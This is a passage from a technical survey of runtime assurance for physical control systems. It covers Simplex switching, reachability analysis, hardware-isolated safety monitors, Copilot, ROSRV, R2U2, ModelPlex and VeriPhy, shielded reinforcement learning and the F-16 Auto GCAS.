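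The 1995 design also assumed that the controllers could determine the plant's state from its sensors. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) describes a University of Illinois laboratory where this assumption failed. A camera system tracked small computer-driven cars, and in 2004 the cars sometimes collided, in part because the system's estimates of their positions were wrong. Crenshaw's Simplex-based redesign reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time in trials. It also gave each position a confidence level, so that other parts of the system could stop a car whose location was uncertain, a fallback that would not have worked for the F-16.

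The remaining drawback was that control often never returned to the advanced controller. This made sense for an upgrade, because a new controller that had driven the plant to the edge of its recoverable set presumably had a bug, and the engineers would want to remove the controller and find the bug. It makes less sense for a robot whose advanced controller is good nearly all the time, because a single gust of wind could leave the robot with the slower controller for the rest of the mission. Returning control is also risky, because switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a plant unstable even if each controller stabilises it on its own. Desai and colleagues later worked out conditions under which a robot can return control to its advanced controller and provably stay safe.

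## Computing when to switch, and protecting the switch (2009 to 2016)

In early Simplex systems, engineers had to work out for each plant where the safe controller should take over, and the boundary they could calculate often left out much of the recoverable set. The safe controller also ran on the same computer as the code it guarded, so an operating system crash could disable both. Researchers at the University of Illinois, including Sha, worked on both problems from 2009, later with colleagues elsewhere.

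### A switching test in two parts

Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the hand-derived boundary with a test that a program can work out from a model of the plant. Sandboxing means confining an untrusted program so that it can do no harm. At each check, the advanced controller stays in charge only if two conditions hold:

1. Every state the plant could reach before the next check is safe.
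2. Every state the plant could be in at the next check is recoverable.

Otherwise the safe controller takes over immediately.

The second condition catches a plant that is safe for now but can no longer stop in time. The first matters when a hazard is thin or the checks are far apart. A drone checked once a second could fly through a power cable and be in open air by the next check. The second condition alone would allow this if the model leaves out the damage from hitting the cable.

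The guarantee follows by induction. If the test passes, the plant stays safe until the next check and is recoverable at that point. If the test fails, the safe controller takes over from a recoverable state. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the advanced controller does, provided, as in the braking example, that the model is accurate, the checks run on time and the readings are correct.

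### Working backward from the crash

A program needs the recoverable set to apply the test. Finding this set is harder for a hybrid system, a plant that follows different equations in different modes. Engineers model such a plant as a hybrid automaton. *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2018) describes a hybrid automaton as essentially a finite-state machine with added variables that change continuously.

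Suppose the drone in the braking example cannot brake at once. Its safe controller first tilts it backward for 0.2 s at constant speed, then brakes at 5 m/s². Tilting and braking are separate modes, and the drone changes from tilting to braking when a clock reaches 0.2 s.

Backward reachability finds the unrecoverable states by running the motion in reverse from the crash. The program starts with every state in which the drone has hit the wall, runs the braking mode backward, and finds that braking fails from any distance shorter than v²/10. It then looks for mode changes that lead into those states. The drone starts braking only after tilting, so it will crash if it finishes tilting closer than v²/10 to the wall. Running the tilting mode backward adds the 0.2v that the drone covers while it tilts. No other mode leads into tilting, so the search ends there. At 5 m/s, the drone is recoverable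 if it is at least 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 m from the wall.

One more backward step, lasting one decision period, gives the switching boundary. It allows every command the motors can carry out, since the advanced controller might issue any of them. In the worst case, the drone accelerates for 0.1 s, covers 0.525 m and reaches 5.5 m/s. It then needs 1.1 m to tilt and 3.025 m to brake. The safe controller therefore has to take over at 4.65 m, compared with 3.55 m for a drone that can brake at once.

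Few plants have formulas this simple, so programs usually cover the unrecoverable states with simple shapes such as boxes. The boxes must contain every unrecoverable state but may also contain some recoverable ones. A coarse covering is therefore still safe, but it makes the safe controller take over earlier than necessary. For some plants the search never ends. The Air Force Research Laboratory report notes that verification is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, so no program can settle every case.

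Another difficulty is that the safe controller is a program that runs at intervals. Each run counts as a mode change, so a controller that runs 50 times a second makes 500 of them in ten seconds. Bak and Johnson, in a paper reprinted in the same report, explain that the error in the computed sets can grow unacceptably over so many changes. They replaced the periodic controller in the model with a continuous one and added a bounded disturbance large enough to cover the difference between the two.

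The number of state variables is usually the biggest obstacle. If a program divides the range of each variable into 100 parts, it has 10,000 combinations to check for a plant with two variables and 10²² for one with eleven. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculated that simulating the safe controller from all 10²² starting points would take 317 million years at a microsecond per simulation. In an hour, a computer could check only about seven parts per variable, which for an angle means steps of 51 degrees, and a year would reduce the steps only to about 20 degrees.

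Simulation also leaves gaps between the starting points. Reachability programs close these gaps by computing with whole sets of states, but describing those sets in detail takes a lot of memory. Bak and colleagues give the example of Flow*, which describes sets with polynomials. It produced about 3 MB of output for ten time steps of a biological model with nine variables, a lot for a small onboard computer to store and consult.

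### Leaving the ellipsoid and coming back

The ellipsoid computed from linear matrix inequalities is quick to check, but it tends to leave out more of the recoverable states as the number of variables grows. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a ball in ten dimensions fills 0.25% of its box. Recoverable sets are not boxes, so these figures only illustrate the trend. The method also excludes every state in which the safe controller would command more than the motors can deliver, although a plant can often recover with its motors at their limit.

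In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015), Bak, Johnson and colleagues kept the ellipsoid but allowed the plant to leave it. The decision module must first show that the plant will break no safety limit while outside and that the safe controller will bring it back. The ellipsoid's existing proof covers all time after the plant returns, so the onboard computation only has to look ahead to that return.

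For the hovering drone, which had to stay within 2 m of a point, this raises the highest speed allowed at that point from the ellipse's 2.24 m/s to about 3.66 m/s. For example, if the drone passes the point at 3 m/s, well outside the ellipse, and the safe controller takes over, the drone re-enters the ellipse after about 0.85 s and turns back 1.64 m from the point. The hardest possible braking could keep the drone within 2 m even at 4.47 m/s. The remaining gap is due to the safe controller, not the shape of the ellipse.

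The decision module has to do this for a whole set of states and finish before its deadline. The algorithm draws a box around the states the plant could be in. An engineer supplies a function that gives limits on how fast each variable can change inside any box. The algorithm uses these limits to estimate how far each face of the box could move in one time step, and marks out a strip of that width beside the face. The plant might move faster inside a strip than inside the box, so the algorithm recalculates the limits there. It rebuilds the strip if the estimated width has doubled or if the face turns out to move outward instead of inward. It then advances time to the earliest moment a face could leave its strip, draws the new box and repeats the procedure.

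Each step covers at least half the intended time, which limits the number of steps. Boxes keep the steps fast, but a box with fixed directions has to grow to contain a rotating set. The algorithm carries the extra states into the next step, so the error builds up. To reduce it, the algorithm halves the time step after each complete pass and starts again, until its time runs out. Each completed pass gives a valid result, though it may be loose, and later passes can tighten it.

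If no pass shows that the plant would return safely, the safe controller takes over. This is safe because the previous check showed that the safe controller could recover from any state the plant might be in by now.

The test system was an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limit on its motor. Bak and colleagues report that the region in which the advanced controller could stay in control was 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone. In their 2014 slides, they estimated from simulations that the largest possible gain was 247%, so the method recovered most of what the ellipsoid had excluded. The later journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the region more loosely as over twice as large. The pendulum is still a small system, and the result does not show how much of the gain would remain with eleven state variables.

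For the journal version, the researchers also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and on small, cheap Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which they describe as the first such computation in real time on embedded hardware. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) points out that many safety-critical systems need a firm upper limit on computation time, so an algorithm that improves its answer for as long as it is allowed to run does not suit every machine. The smallest limit Lübke and Schupp achieved for their own version was about 33 milliseconds, on an Infineon microprocessor. That would fit within the drone's decision period of 100 milliseconds, but not within the 20 milliseconds available to a controller that runs 50 times a second.

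*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes the same trade-off: computing on board is the least restrictive approach but risks missing deadlines on embedded computers, while fixed ellipsoids take little computation but are conservative for nonlinear plants. Computing on board also lets the decision module account for things nobody knew in advance. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the decision module of a small racing car computes where the car and its opponents could go over a short period, and switches controllers if those regions overlap.

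According to the Air Force Research Laboratory report, the early results covered only a single hybrid automaton. The report raises the questions of what a fallback for a whole swarm of robots would be and what might happen if every robot switched to its own fallback at once.

### Moving the trusted part to separate hardware

A missed deadline need not be dangerous if the safe controller takes over whenever the computation fails to finish. But the decision module has to make that switch on time, and a faulty operating system might not run the module at all. The original Simplex design protected the safety unit with separate memory and a high priority, but relied on the operating system to enforce both. Late scheduling later caused crashes in Desai and colleagues' drone tests.

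In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) gave the trusted components their own hardware. The advanced controller runs on an ordinary processor, while the safe controller and the decision module run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits. If the operating system or the main processor fails, the FPGA can still control the plant.

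The separation only works if every command passes through the FPGA. In a later prototype, the main computer has no direct connection to the motor. The FPGA reads the sensors and copies the readings into memory that the main computer can access. The advanced controller calculates a command and writes it to that memory. The decision module then compares the plant's state with the proposed command and sends the motor either that command or the safe controller's.

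Bak and colleagues also automated part of the design process, including a check of the system's architecture and the generation of the hardware code. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum by introducing faults into the advanced controller and the operating system, and found that it withstood them. They also designed a pacemaker this way and compared its safety guarantees with those of an older model, but this comparison did not test how often the pacemaker fails. Bak's industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), used model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states, to help create and verify the decision logic before it was turned into hardware code.

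The FPGA now has to be correct, but the researchers give the usual Simplex argument that the trusted part has much less to do than the advanced controller and need not change when that controller does. A separate chip adds cost, though, and later designs for neural controllers instead used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts.

### Timing as a sign of tampering

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted System-Level Simplex to defend against malicious software. Its main example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to change the speed of motors. The motors normally ran at between 807 and 1,210 Hz, but the worm drove them up to 1,410 Hz and then down to 2 Hz, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

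Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) monitors the untrusted computer as well as the plant. Simple control code takes almost the same time on every run, so code added by an attacker is likely to change how long it takes. The untrusted computer sends the FPGA a message when the controller starts and another when it finishes. If the second message arrives too early or too late, the safe controller takes over.

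The monitor also has to cover the time between the controller's runs. The pendulum controller needed about 5 microseconds every 20 milliseconds, so the processor was idle more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker could have let the controller run normally and done damage in between. The computer therefore also sends regular messages while it is idle, and a gap in those messages also triggers the switch.

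In the tests, the controller normally took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds to run, and the monitor accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. Mohan and colleagues imitated malware by adding a loop of arithmetic that ran 1, 10 or 100 times, and even the shortest loop pushed the run time outside the accepted range. The monitor could detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they had the compromised controller apply full voltage to topple the pendulum, and a decision module that monitored only the plant took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the problem.

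The researchers obtained these results under favourable conditions, with interrupts disabled, the controller on its own processor core and the neighbouring core switched off. Even so, delays on the connection to the FPGA occasionally made the harmless controller take much longer than usual, and a strict monitor would have treated those delays as attacks. They blame their off-the-shelf computer and expect a purpose-built real-time system to avoid the problem. Control code with many branches is also harder to monitor because its normal timing varies more, although it can send the FPGA a message at each branch to narrow the range of expected times.

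An attacker might also avoid detection by sending the timing messages at the right moments, since they come from the computer under attack. An attack that changed only a number in the controller, such as a target speed, and left its instructions alone would also look normal to the timing monitor. The monitor can give an earlier warning of other attacks, but the safety guarantee still comes from the ordinary Simplex check of the plant's state, which decides when to switch.

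S3A also makes control software harder to replace, although Simplex was meant to let engineers replace it freely. Each new controller needs a new timing profile, so Mohan and colleagues assume that updates are rare and that trusted engineers install them in person. This assumption is reasonable for a power station but would be awkward for robots that receive frequent updates over a network.

### False readings and unlisted hazards

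Separate hardware can't correct false sensor data. Suppose the range sensor on the drone in the original braking example reads a metre too long. When the drone is 2.6 m from the wall, the decision module receives a distance of 3.6 m, just beyond the switching distance, and leaves the advanced controller in charge. The drone can then hit the wall, just as it could after a late switch, even though the FPGA is working correctly and the timing monitor raises no alarm.

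Connecting the sensors directly to the FPGA prevents malware on the main computer from altering the readings before they reach the decision module, but it does not help if a sensor is faulty or an attacker spoofs it from outside. In the S3A prototype, the readings also passed through a small Arduino microcontroller on their way to the FPGA, so the microcontroller had to be trustworthy too.

Neither design can prevent a kind of harm that nobody listed in advance. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that a decision module with no rule about motor frequency would have let Stuxnet's damaging commands through. A timing monitor might have detected the added code, but the motors would have had no protection if the attacker had imitated the normal timing.

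## Monitors built from written rules and proofs (2010 to 2018)

Engineers can make mistakes when they write monitors by hand. From 2010, researchers built tools that generate monitors from formal statements. Most of these tools start from a rule written by an engineer, but ModelPlex starts from a proof that a mathematical model of the plant is safe.

### Copilot: small monitors for flight software

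Copilot, which dates from 2010, is a language in which engineers write monitors as equations between streams. A stream is an endless sequence of values, one for each time step. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermostat in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. One stream holds temperature readings and another holds the average of the last five. Two true-or-false streams record whether that average is below 18°C or above 21°C. When either is true, the monitor calls a function supplied by the engineer to turn the heating on or off.

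Copilot's compiler translates the equations into C. For the thermostat, it produces an array of five temperatures and a function that runs once per time step. The function tests the average, calls the heating functions if necessary, and overwrites the oldest temperature with the newest. Copilot rejects equations that need future values or an unlimited history, so a monitor always fits in a fixed amount of memory. The generated code has no loops or recursion, so every step always finishes.

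In this example the function tests the average before it stores the new reading, so a reading has no effect until the next step. This delay hardly matters for heating, but a drone flying at 5 m/s with a check every 0.1 s would travel half a metre in that time, and its switching distance would have to allow for it.

A compiler can also introduce errors. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove that each monitor's C program calls the same functions with the same arguments as its equations require. When they ran it on Copilot's own test examples, they found memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, the compiled sign function returned 1 instead of 0 when given zero. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs.

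Such a proof cannot show that the engineer wrote the right rule. In *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Dutle, Munoz and colleagues (2020) tried to make wrong rules less likely by letting engineers write requirements in restricted English. One tool translates the sentences into temporal logic, and another, Copilot, turns the result into monitors that run in flight inside ICAROUS, a software system for autonomous drones.

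NASA was still using Copilot in 2026 for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot monitor calls a function that could write a line in a log or order a landing, so whether the monitor enforces anything depends on that function. CopilotVerifier does not check the function.

### ROSRV: blocking messages inside a robot

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used framework in which a robot's software runs as separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. In its original version, any node could send any message, including one that shut down another node. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the danger in *ROSRV* using the LandShark, a wheeled robot that could shoot itself with its own paintball gun.

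ROS nodes find each other through a directory called the Master. A node that needs camera images, for example, looks up the address of the node that publishes them. ROSRV puts its own program between the nodes and the Master and gives out the address of a monitor instead. Messages then pass through the monitor, which can forward, change or drop them. Neither ROS nor the robot's own programs need to change.

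The rule for the paintball gun is a few lines long. Whenever a message reports the gun's tilt, the monitor records whether the angle is above −0.45, which means the gun is not pointing at the robot. When a command to fire arrives, the monitor drops it unless the last recorded angle was safe. The angle is initially set to unsafe, so the gun can't fire before the first report. But if the reports stop after a safe one, the monitor keeps allowing shots, even if the gun has since moved.

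Monitoring with ROSRV delayed messages by a few milliseconds when more than ten nodes were running. ROSRV can also restrict which commands each sender may issue, but it identifies senders by network address, which an attacker may be able to fake. Huang and colleagues had not proved that the generated monitors were correct.

ROSRV was built for a 2012-era version of ROS. A later framework, ROSMonitoring, does similar work on ROS 2, the successor to ROS. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) added support for requests that expect a reply, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the framework to long-running tasks such as driving to a destination. If the monitor only drops a request to start such a task, the program that sent it waits indefinitely, so the monitor has to send back a refusal. If the task has already started, the monitor has to cancel it.

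They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Without the monitor, the robot obeyed a command to open its gripper while driving and dropped the box it was carrying. With the monitor, it kept hold of the box and drove on. The rules let the robot start driving only if its arm is folded or in its carrying position, and they forbid new arm movements during the drive. As written, the rules still allow an arm movement to continue during the drive if it began just before the request to drive.

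Monitoring noticeably slowed short tasks. In a benchmark of 7,600 settings where each task computed only a few numbers, it made the median run 6.5 times slower. With a single pair of programs, it added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per task for most task sizes. This delay is negligible when a robot drives across a room, but not when it starts many brief tasks each second.

### R2U2 and rules with deadlines

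R2U2 is a monitor for aircraft, spacecraft and robots that runs either as software or on an FPGA. Its designers first used it on unmanned aircraft, where it had to run without disturbing the certified flight software. In R2U2, filters clean up the sensor signals, and simple tests turn them into true-or-false statements such as "the altitude is above 50 m". Observers then check whether these statements, as they change over time, satisfy rules written in temporal logic. Finally, a Bayesian network, which models how likely various causes are, can combine the results to estimate which component has failed.

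Many of these rules have deadlines. Suppose a drone must start to climb within three clock ticks whenever another aircraft comes close. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to temporal logic, the rule is

G(close → F[0,3] climb),

where G means "always" and F[0,3] means "at some point between now and three ticks from now". The table follows a monitor through nine ticks.

| Tick | Aircraft close | Drone climbing | Monitor's report |
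|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no deadline running |
| 2 | yes | no | undecided, deadline at tick 5 |
| 3 | no | no | undecided, two ticks left |
| 4 | no | yes | deadline met |
| 5 | no | no | no deadline running |
| 6 | yes | no | undecided, deadline at tick 9 |
| 7 | no | no | undecided, two ticks left |
| 8 | no | no | undecided, one tick left |
| 9 | no | no | rule broken |

While the outcome is undecided, the monitor can correctly report only that fact and the time remaining. This takes very little memory, because one counter for the oldest unanswered encounter is enough. The monitor can never report during the flight that the whole rule has been kept, because another aircraft might still appear.

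Engineers can also write the rule about the past, requiring that if an aircraft was close three ticks ago, the drone has climbed since. Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer designed hardware observers for such rules in *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems* (2013). The monitor can evaluate the rule as true or false at every tick, but it still can't report the missed climb before tick 9.

An enforcer has to act before the monitor reaches a verdict. If the autopilot needs one tick to start a climb, the enforcer must command the climb by tick 8, while the monitor still reports "undecided". The enforcer must therefore account for how long the response takes as well as what the rule requires.

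R2U2 reports and diagnoses problems, but other software or people must respond to them. Engineers later adapted it for Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The monitor had to fit into the spare space on a chip that also controlled one of the robot's joints, and operators had to be able to change its rules from the ground. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) cites a third version of R2U2, with redesigned tools for writing rules and estimating the resources the rules need.

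### ModelPlex: checking the model as well as the controller

Copilot, ROSRV and R2U2 check whether a system follows the rules they are given, but they cannot show that following those rules keeps the system safe. Showing that for a moving machine requires a proof about its physics, and the proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) generates monitors that check whether the real plant behaves like its model. The model is written in differential dynamic logic, a language that combines a controller's choices with differential equations for the plant's motion. The engineer first proves that every run of the model is safe. The monitor then takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model has any run that leads from one to the other.

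Checking directly whether the model allows the step between two measurements would mean solving differential equations and searching through possible choices while the machine is moving. A theorem prover reduces this check beforehand to arithmetic on the two measurements, so the onboard computer only has to insert the numbers. The prover also proves that whenever the arithmetic test passes, the model allows the step.

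In their fuller account, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain why a monitor must do more than check whether the plant is still in a state the proof covers. Once the plant is outside those states, the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback will work.

### A braking car

Consider a car driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The model allows accelerations from −5 to 2 m/s², and the controller runs every 0.5 s. If the car is at distance d and speed v, the controller may choose an acceleration a only if the car could still stop after holding it for one period T:

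d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b),

where b is the braking strength, 5 m/s². If no other choice passes, the car must brake fully.

ModelPlex produces a controller monitor, which applies this test to each command before the car carries it out. If the car is 16 m from the obstacle, accelerating at 2 m/s² would require 17.35 m, so the monitor replaces that command with braking. Holding a steady speed requires 15 m, so the monitor allows it. So far this is the same as the Simplex test, except that a program derived it from a proof.

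The model monitor checks what happened afterwards. The car holds its speed for half a second and is now 11 m away. Holding it any longer would fail the test, so the controller commands full braking. The model predicts that after another half second the car will be doing 7.5 m/s at a distance of 6.625 m. On a wet road that cuts braking to 4 m/s², it is doing 8 m/s at 6.5 m instead. Full braking cannot lead to that state in the model, so the monitor raises the alarm and triggers the fallback, which is to brake. The car is already braking, but it needs 8 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

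The monitor detected that the model was wrong, but by then the car could no longer avoid a crash. As in the earlier braking example, the engineer could have prevented the crash by assuming weaker brakes from the start.

ModelPlex also has a prediction monitor, which passes a command only if the car will still be in a state covered by the proof at the next check, even if its motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount. Suppose a downhill slope could add 1 m/s². A car 16 m away that is told to hold its speed could be doing 10.5 m/s by the next check, with 10.875 m left and 11.025 m needed to stop. The prediction monitor therefore rejects the command, which the controller monitor passed. Mitsch and Platzer state that the error must have a known limit, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the plant may do anything.

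Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so a model monitor needs a tolerance loose enough to avoid constantly interrupting the car but tight enough to catch real faults. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to physical systems whose state can be only partly measured by sensors.

The generated tests were small enough for modest computers. In the 2016 work, controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operators. An earlier version of the tool generated one with 2,452 for the speed-limit system.

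Mitsch and Platzer also simulated the water tank, whose controller ran every two seconds. Four seconds in, the controller tried to let in too much water, and the controller monitor replaced the command. Later, an extra inflow began that was not in the model, and the model monitor detected it at the next check. A monitor that tested only the commands would have missed it. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing, though partly because the extra inflow was small. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this check on the physics as one of the main differences from a Simplex monitor.

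### VeriPhy: from the proof to machine code

Translating a proved formula into a running program can introduce errors. For instance, the proof uses real numbers, but a processor rounds them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that extends the proof to the machine code.

VeriPhy stores each quantity as a pair of whole numbers, one at or below the true value and one at or above it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the safety test on a command is unknown, the program uses the fallback, so rounding can make the robot more cautious but not less safe. A compiler that has been proved correct then produces the machine code. The tools generate all this automatically once the engineer has proved the model safe. SOTER, also published in 2018, generates its decision module automatically too, but from a program's declarations.

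Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Its controller may drive only if the obstacle is farther away than the robot could travel before the next check. At top speed, with checks at most 220 milliseconds apart, that distance is 5.5 cm. The model monitor allows the robot to deviate from its exact predicted position as long as it still has enough room for the time left before the next check.

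A deliberately faulty controller sped the robot up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed the obstacle when it moved away.

VeriPhy's proof depends on conditions that the code cannot ensure. In the model, the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm, so the team subtracted that distance from the sensor readings. The sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time, and the proof does not cover obstacles it misses. The guarantee also ends if the model monitor fails, because VeriPhy then leaves its control loop and runs recovery code that nobody has proved safe.

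In 2019, members of the group turned to robots that follow waypoints. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, they later rebuilt the method on a different logic to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

### Limiting a learning agent

A controller that learns by trial and error has to try actions without knowing their results, which is dangerous on a real car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used ModelPlex monitors to restrict which actions the controller could try. At about the same time, other researchers were using temporal logic to compute shields for learning agents.

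At each step, the algorithm checks whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer proved that the agent stays safe throughout learning as long as the model is accurate. If the last movement did not fit, the algorithm lets the agent choose any action. This is the opposite of Simplex, which switches to the safe controller after an alarm. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so the agent may do better by experimenting, but this is risky and their proof does not cover it.

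They tested the method in a simple simulation of a car following another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controller from each of 12,848 starting states:

| Outcome | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitors eliminated crashes, as the proof guaranteed, but the car followed successfully from fewer than 4% of the starting states. In most cases where it would have crashed, it fell behind instead. The monitors always permit the action that increases the gap, so a car can satisfy them by dropping back indefinitely. The unrestricted learner followed even less successfully, which suggests that the learning method itself was weak.

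Fulton and Platzer then violated the assumption behind the proof by moving the cars two units closer together at random on 5% of steps. Between 3 and 7 starting states led to crashes with the monitored controllers, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,500 with the unrestricted ones. They also rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes, which reduced the crashes from 41 to 34 when disturbances occurred on half of all steps.

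## Runtime assurance in aircraft (2010 to 2026)

The best-documented automatic override in everyday service is on the F-16 fighter, where the unproved controller it overrides is a human pilot. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot has passed out or become disoriented. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

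The Air Force first tried monitors that only gave warnings. It put six warning systems on the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Pilots ignored or switched off alarms that sounded too early, and a pilot who had lost consciousness could not respond to an alarm.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre and then hands control back to the pilot. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, re-examined that decision in 2003. The accident study behind it had left out flying hours, so nobody could turn its crash counts into rates. With the hours added, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat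 or mechanical failure.

### Predicting the recovery

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map. Skoog describes the next steps in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software scans the map ahead of the aircraft, sorts the points by distance and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This turns the landscape into a single outline and treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

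The software also predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, the equipment it is carrying and the available thrust. The recovery starts if the predicted path would touch the outline, with allowances for errors in both.

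Auto GCAS tests only whether one known manoeuvre would still work from the aircraft's present state, whereas the ellipsoid methods in the F-16 landing study computed the whole set of recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues call the Auto GCAS approach implicit. It suits complicated systems because simulating one manoeuvre takes far less computation than mapping every safe state, but it depends on an accurate prediction, and errors tend to grow as the prediction gets longer.

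Earlier warning systems often used height above the ground, but Auto GCAS uses the available reaction time, which is how long the aircraft can stay on its present course before the recovery maneuver would fail. A rough calculation shows why time works better. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll level, and then curves upward with a net acceleration of 4 g, since gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull.

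| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull-up | Height at which to start, with 0.5 s to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m | 15 m | 68 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 137 m | 287 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 510 m | 770 m |

An alarm set at 770 m would go off on every low-level flight, while one set at 68 m would go off too late in a steep dive.

### Keeping out of the pilot's way

Pilots objected to a computer that could take control of their aircraft. According to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, they insisted on final authority, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. They became less insistent after extensive testing, but the version in service still has an override. Pilots can also switch the system off, so it would not have protected them if it had annoyed them enough to do that.

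The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements: do no harm, then avoid interfering with the mission, then prevent collisions. In the terms of enforcement theory, they put transparency ahead of soundness. Simplex switches to the safe controller when it cannot show that the plant will remain recoverable. Auto GCAS is meant to act only when intervening is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, and otherwise it leaves the pilot in control. This is sensible when the pilot is nearly always flying safely and a sudden pull-up could hit another aircraft, but it means accepting some crashes. The design target was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision in the historical record.

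To learn what pilots would count as a nuisance, the team had them fly towards terrain and pull up by hand when they reached their own limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Air Force Magazine reports that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, by which point a pilot who was able to pull up would already have done so.

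Such a late trigger leaves little room for error. In the 10° dive above, the aircraft descends about 9 m in a quarter of a second. Any error in the map or the predicted path beyond the built-in allowances must stay within those 9 m.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots also trusted the system more because it flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves, and because two arrowheads on the cockpit display moved toward each other as a recovery approached. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much might fly more aggressively, expecting it to intervene and using the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can still fly. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had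 before.

### The tests and the saves

The test programme, which ended in autumn 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro. The plan in Skoog's slides included dives of up to 90° and flight upside down. Over smooth ground, crews would start with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare and work down to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

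If those 1,670 pull-ups were independent samples of the emergencies pilots meet in service, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But they were planned tests, so the figure is better evidence of how reliably the manoeuvre works than of how well the designers anticipated real accidents.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

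The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both pilot totals exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

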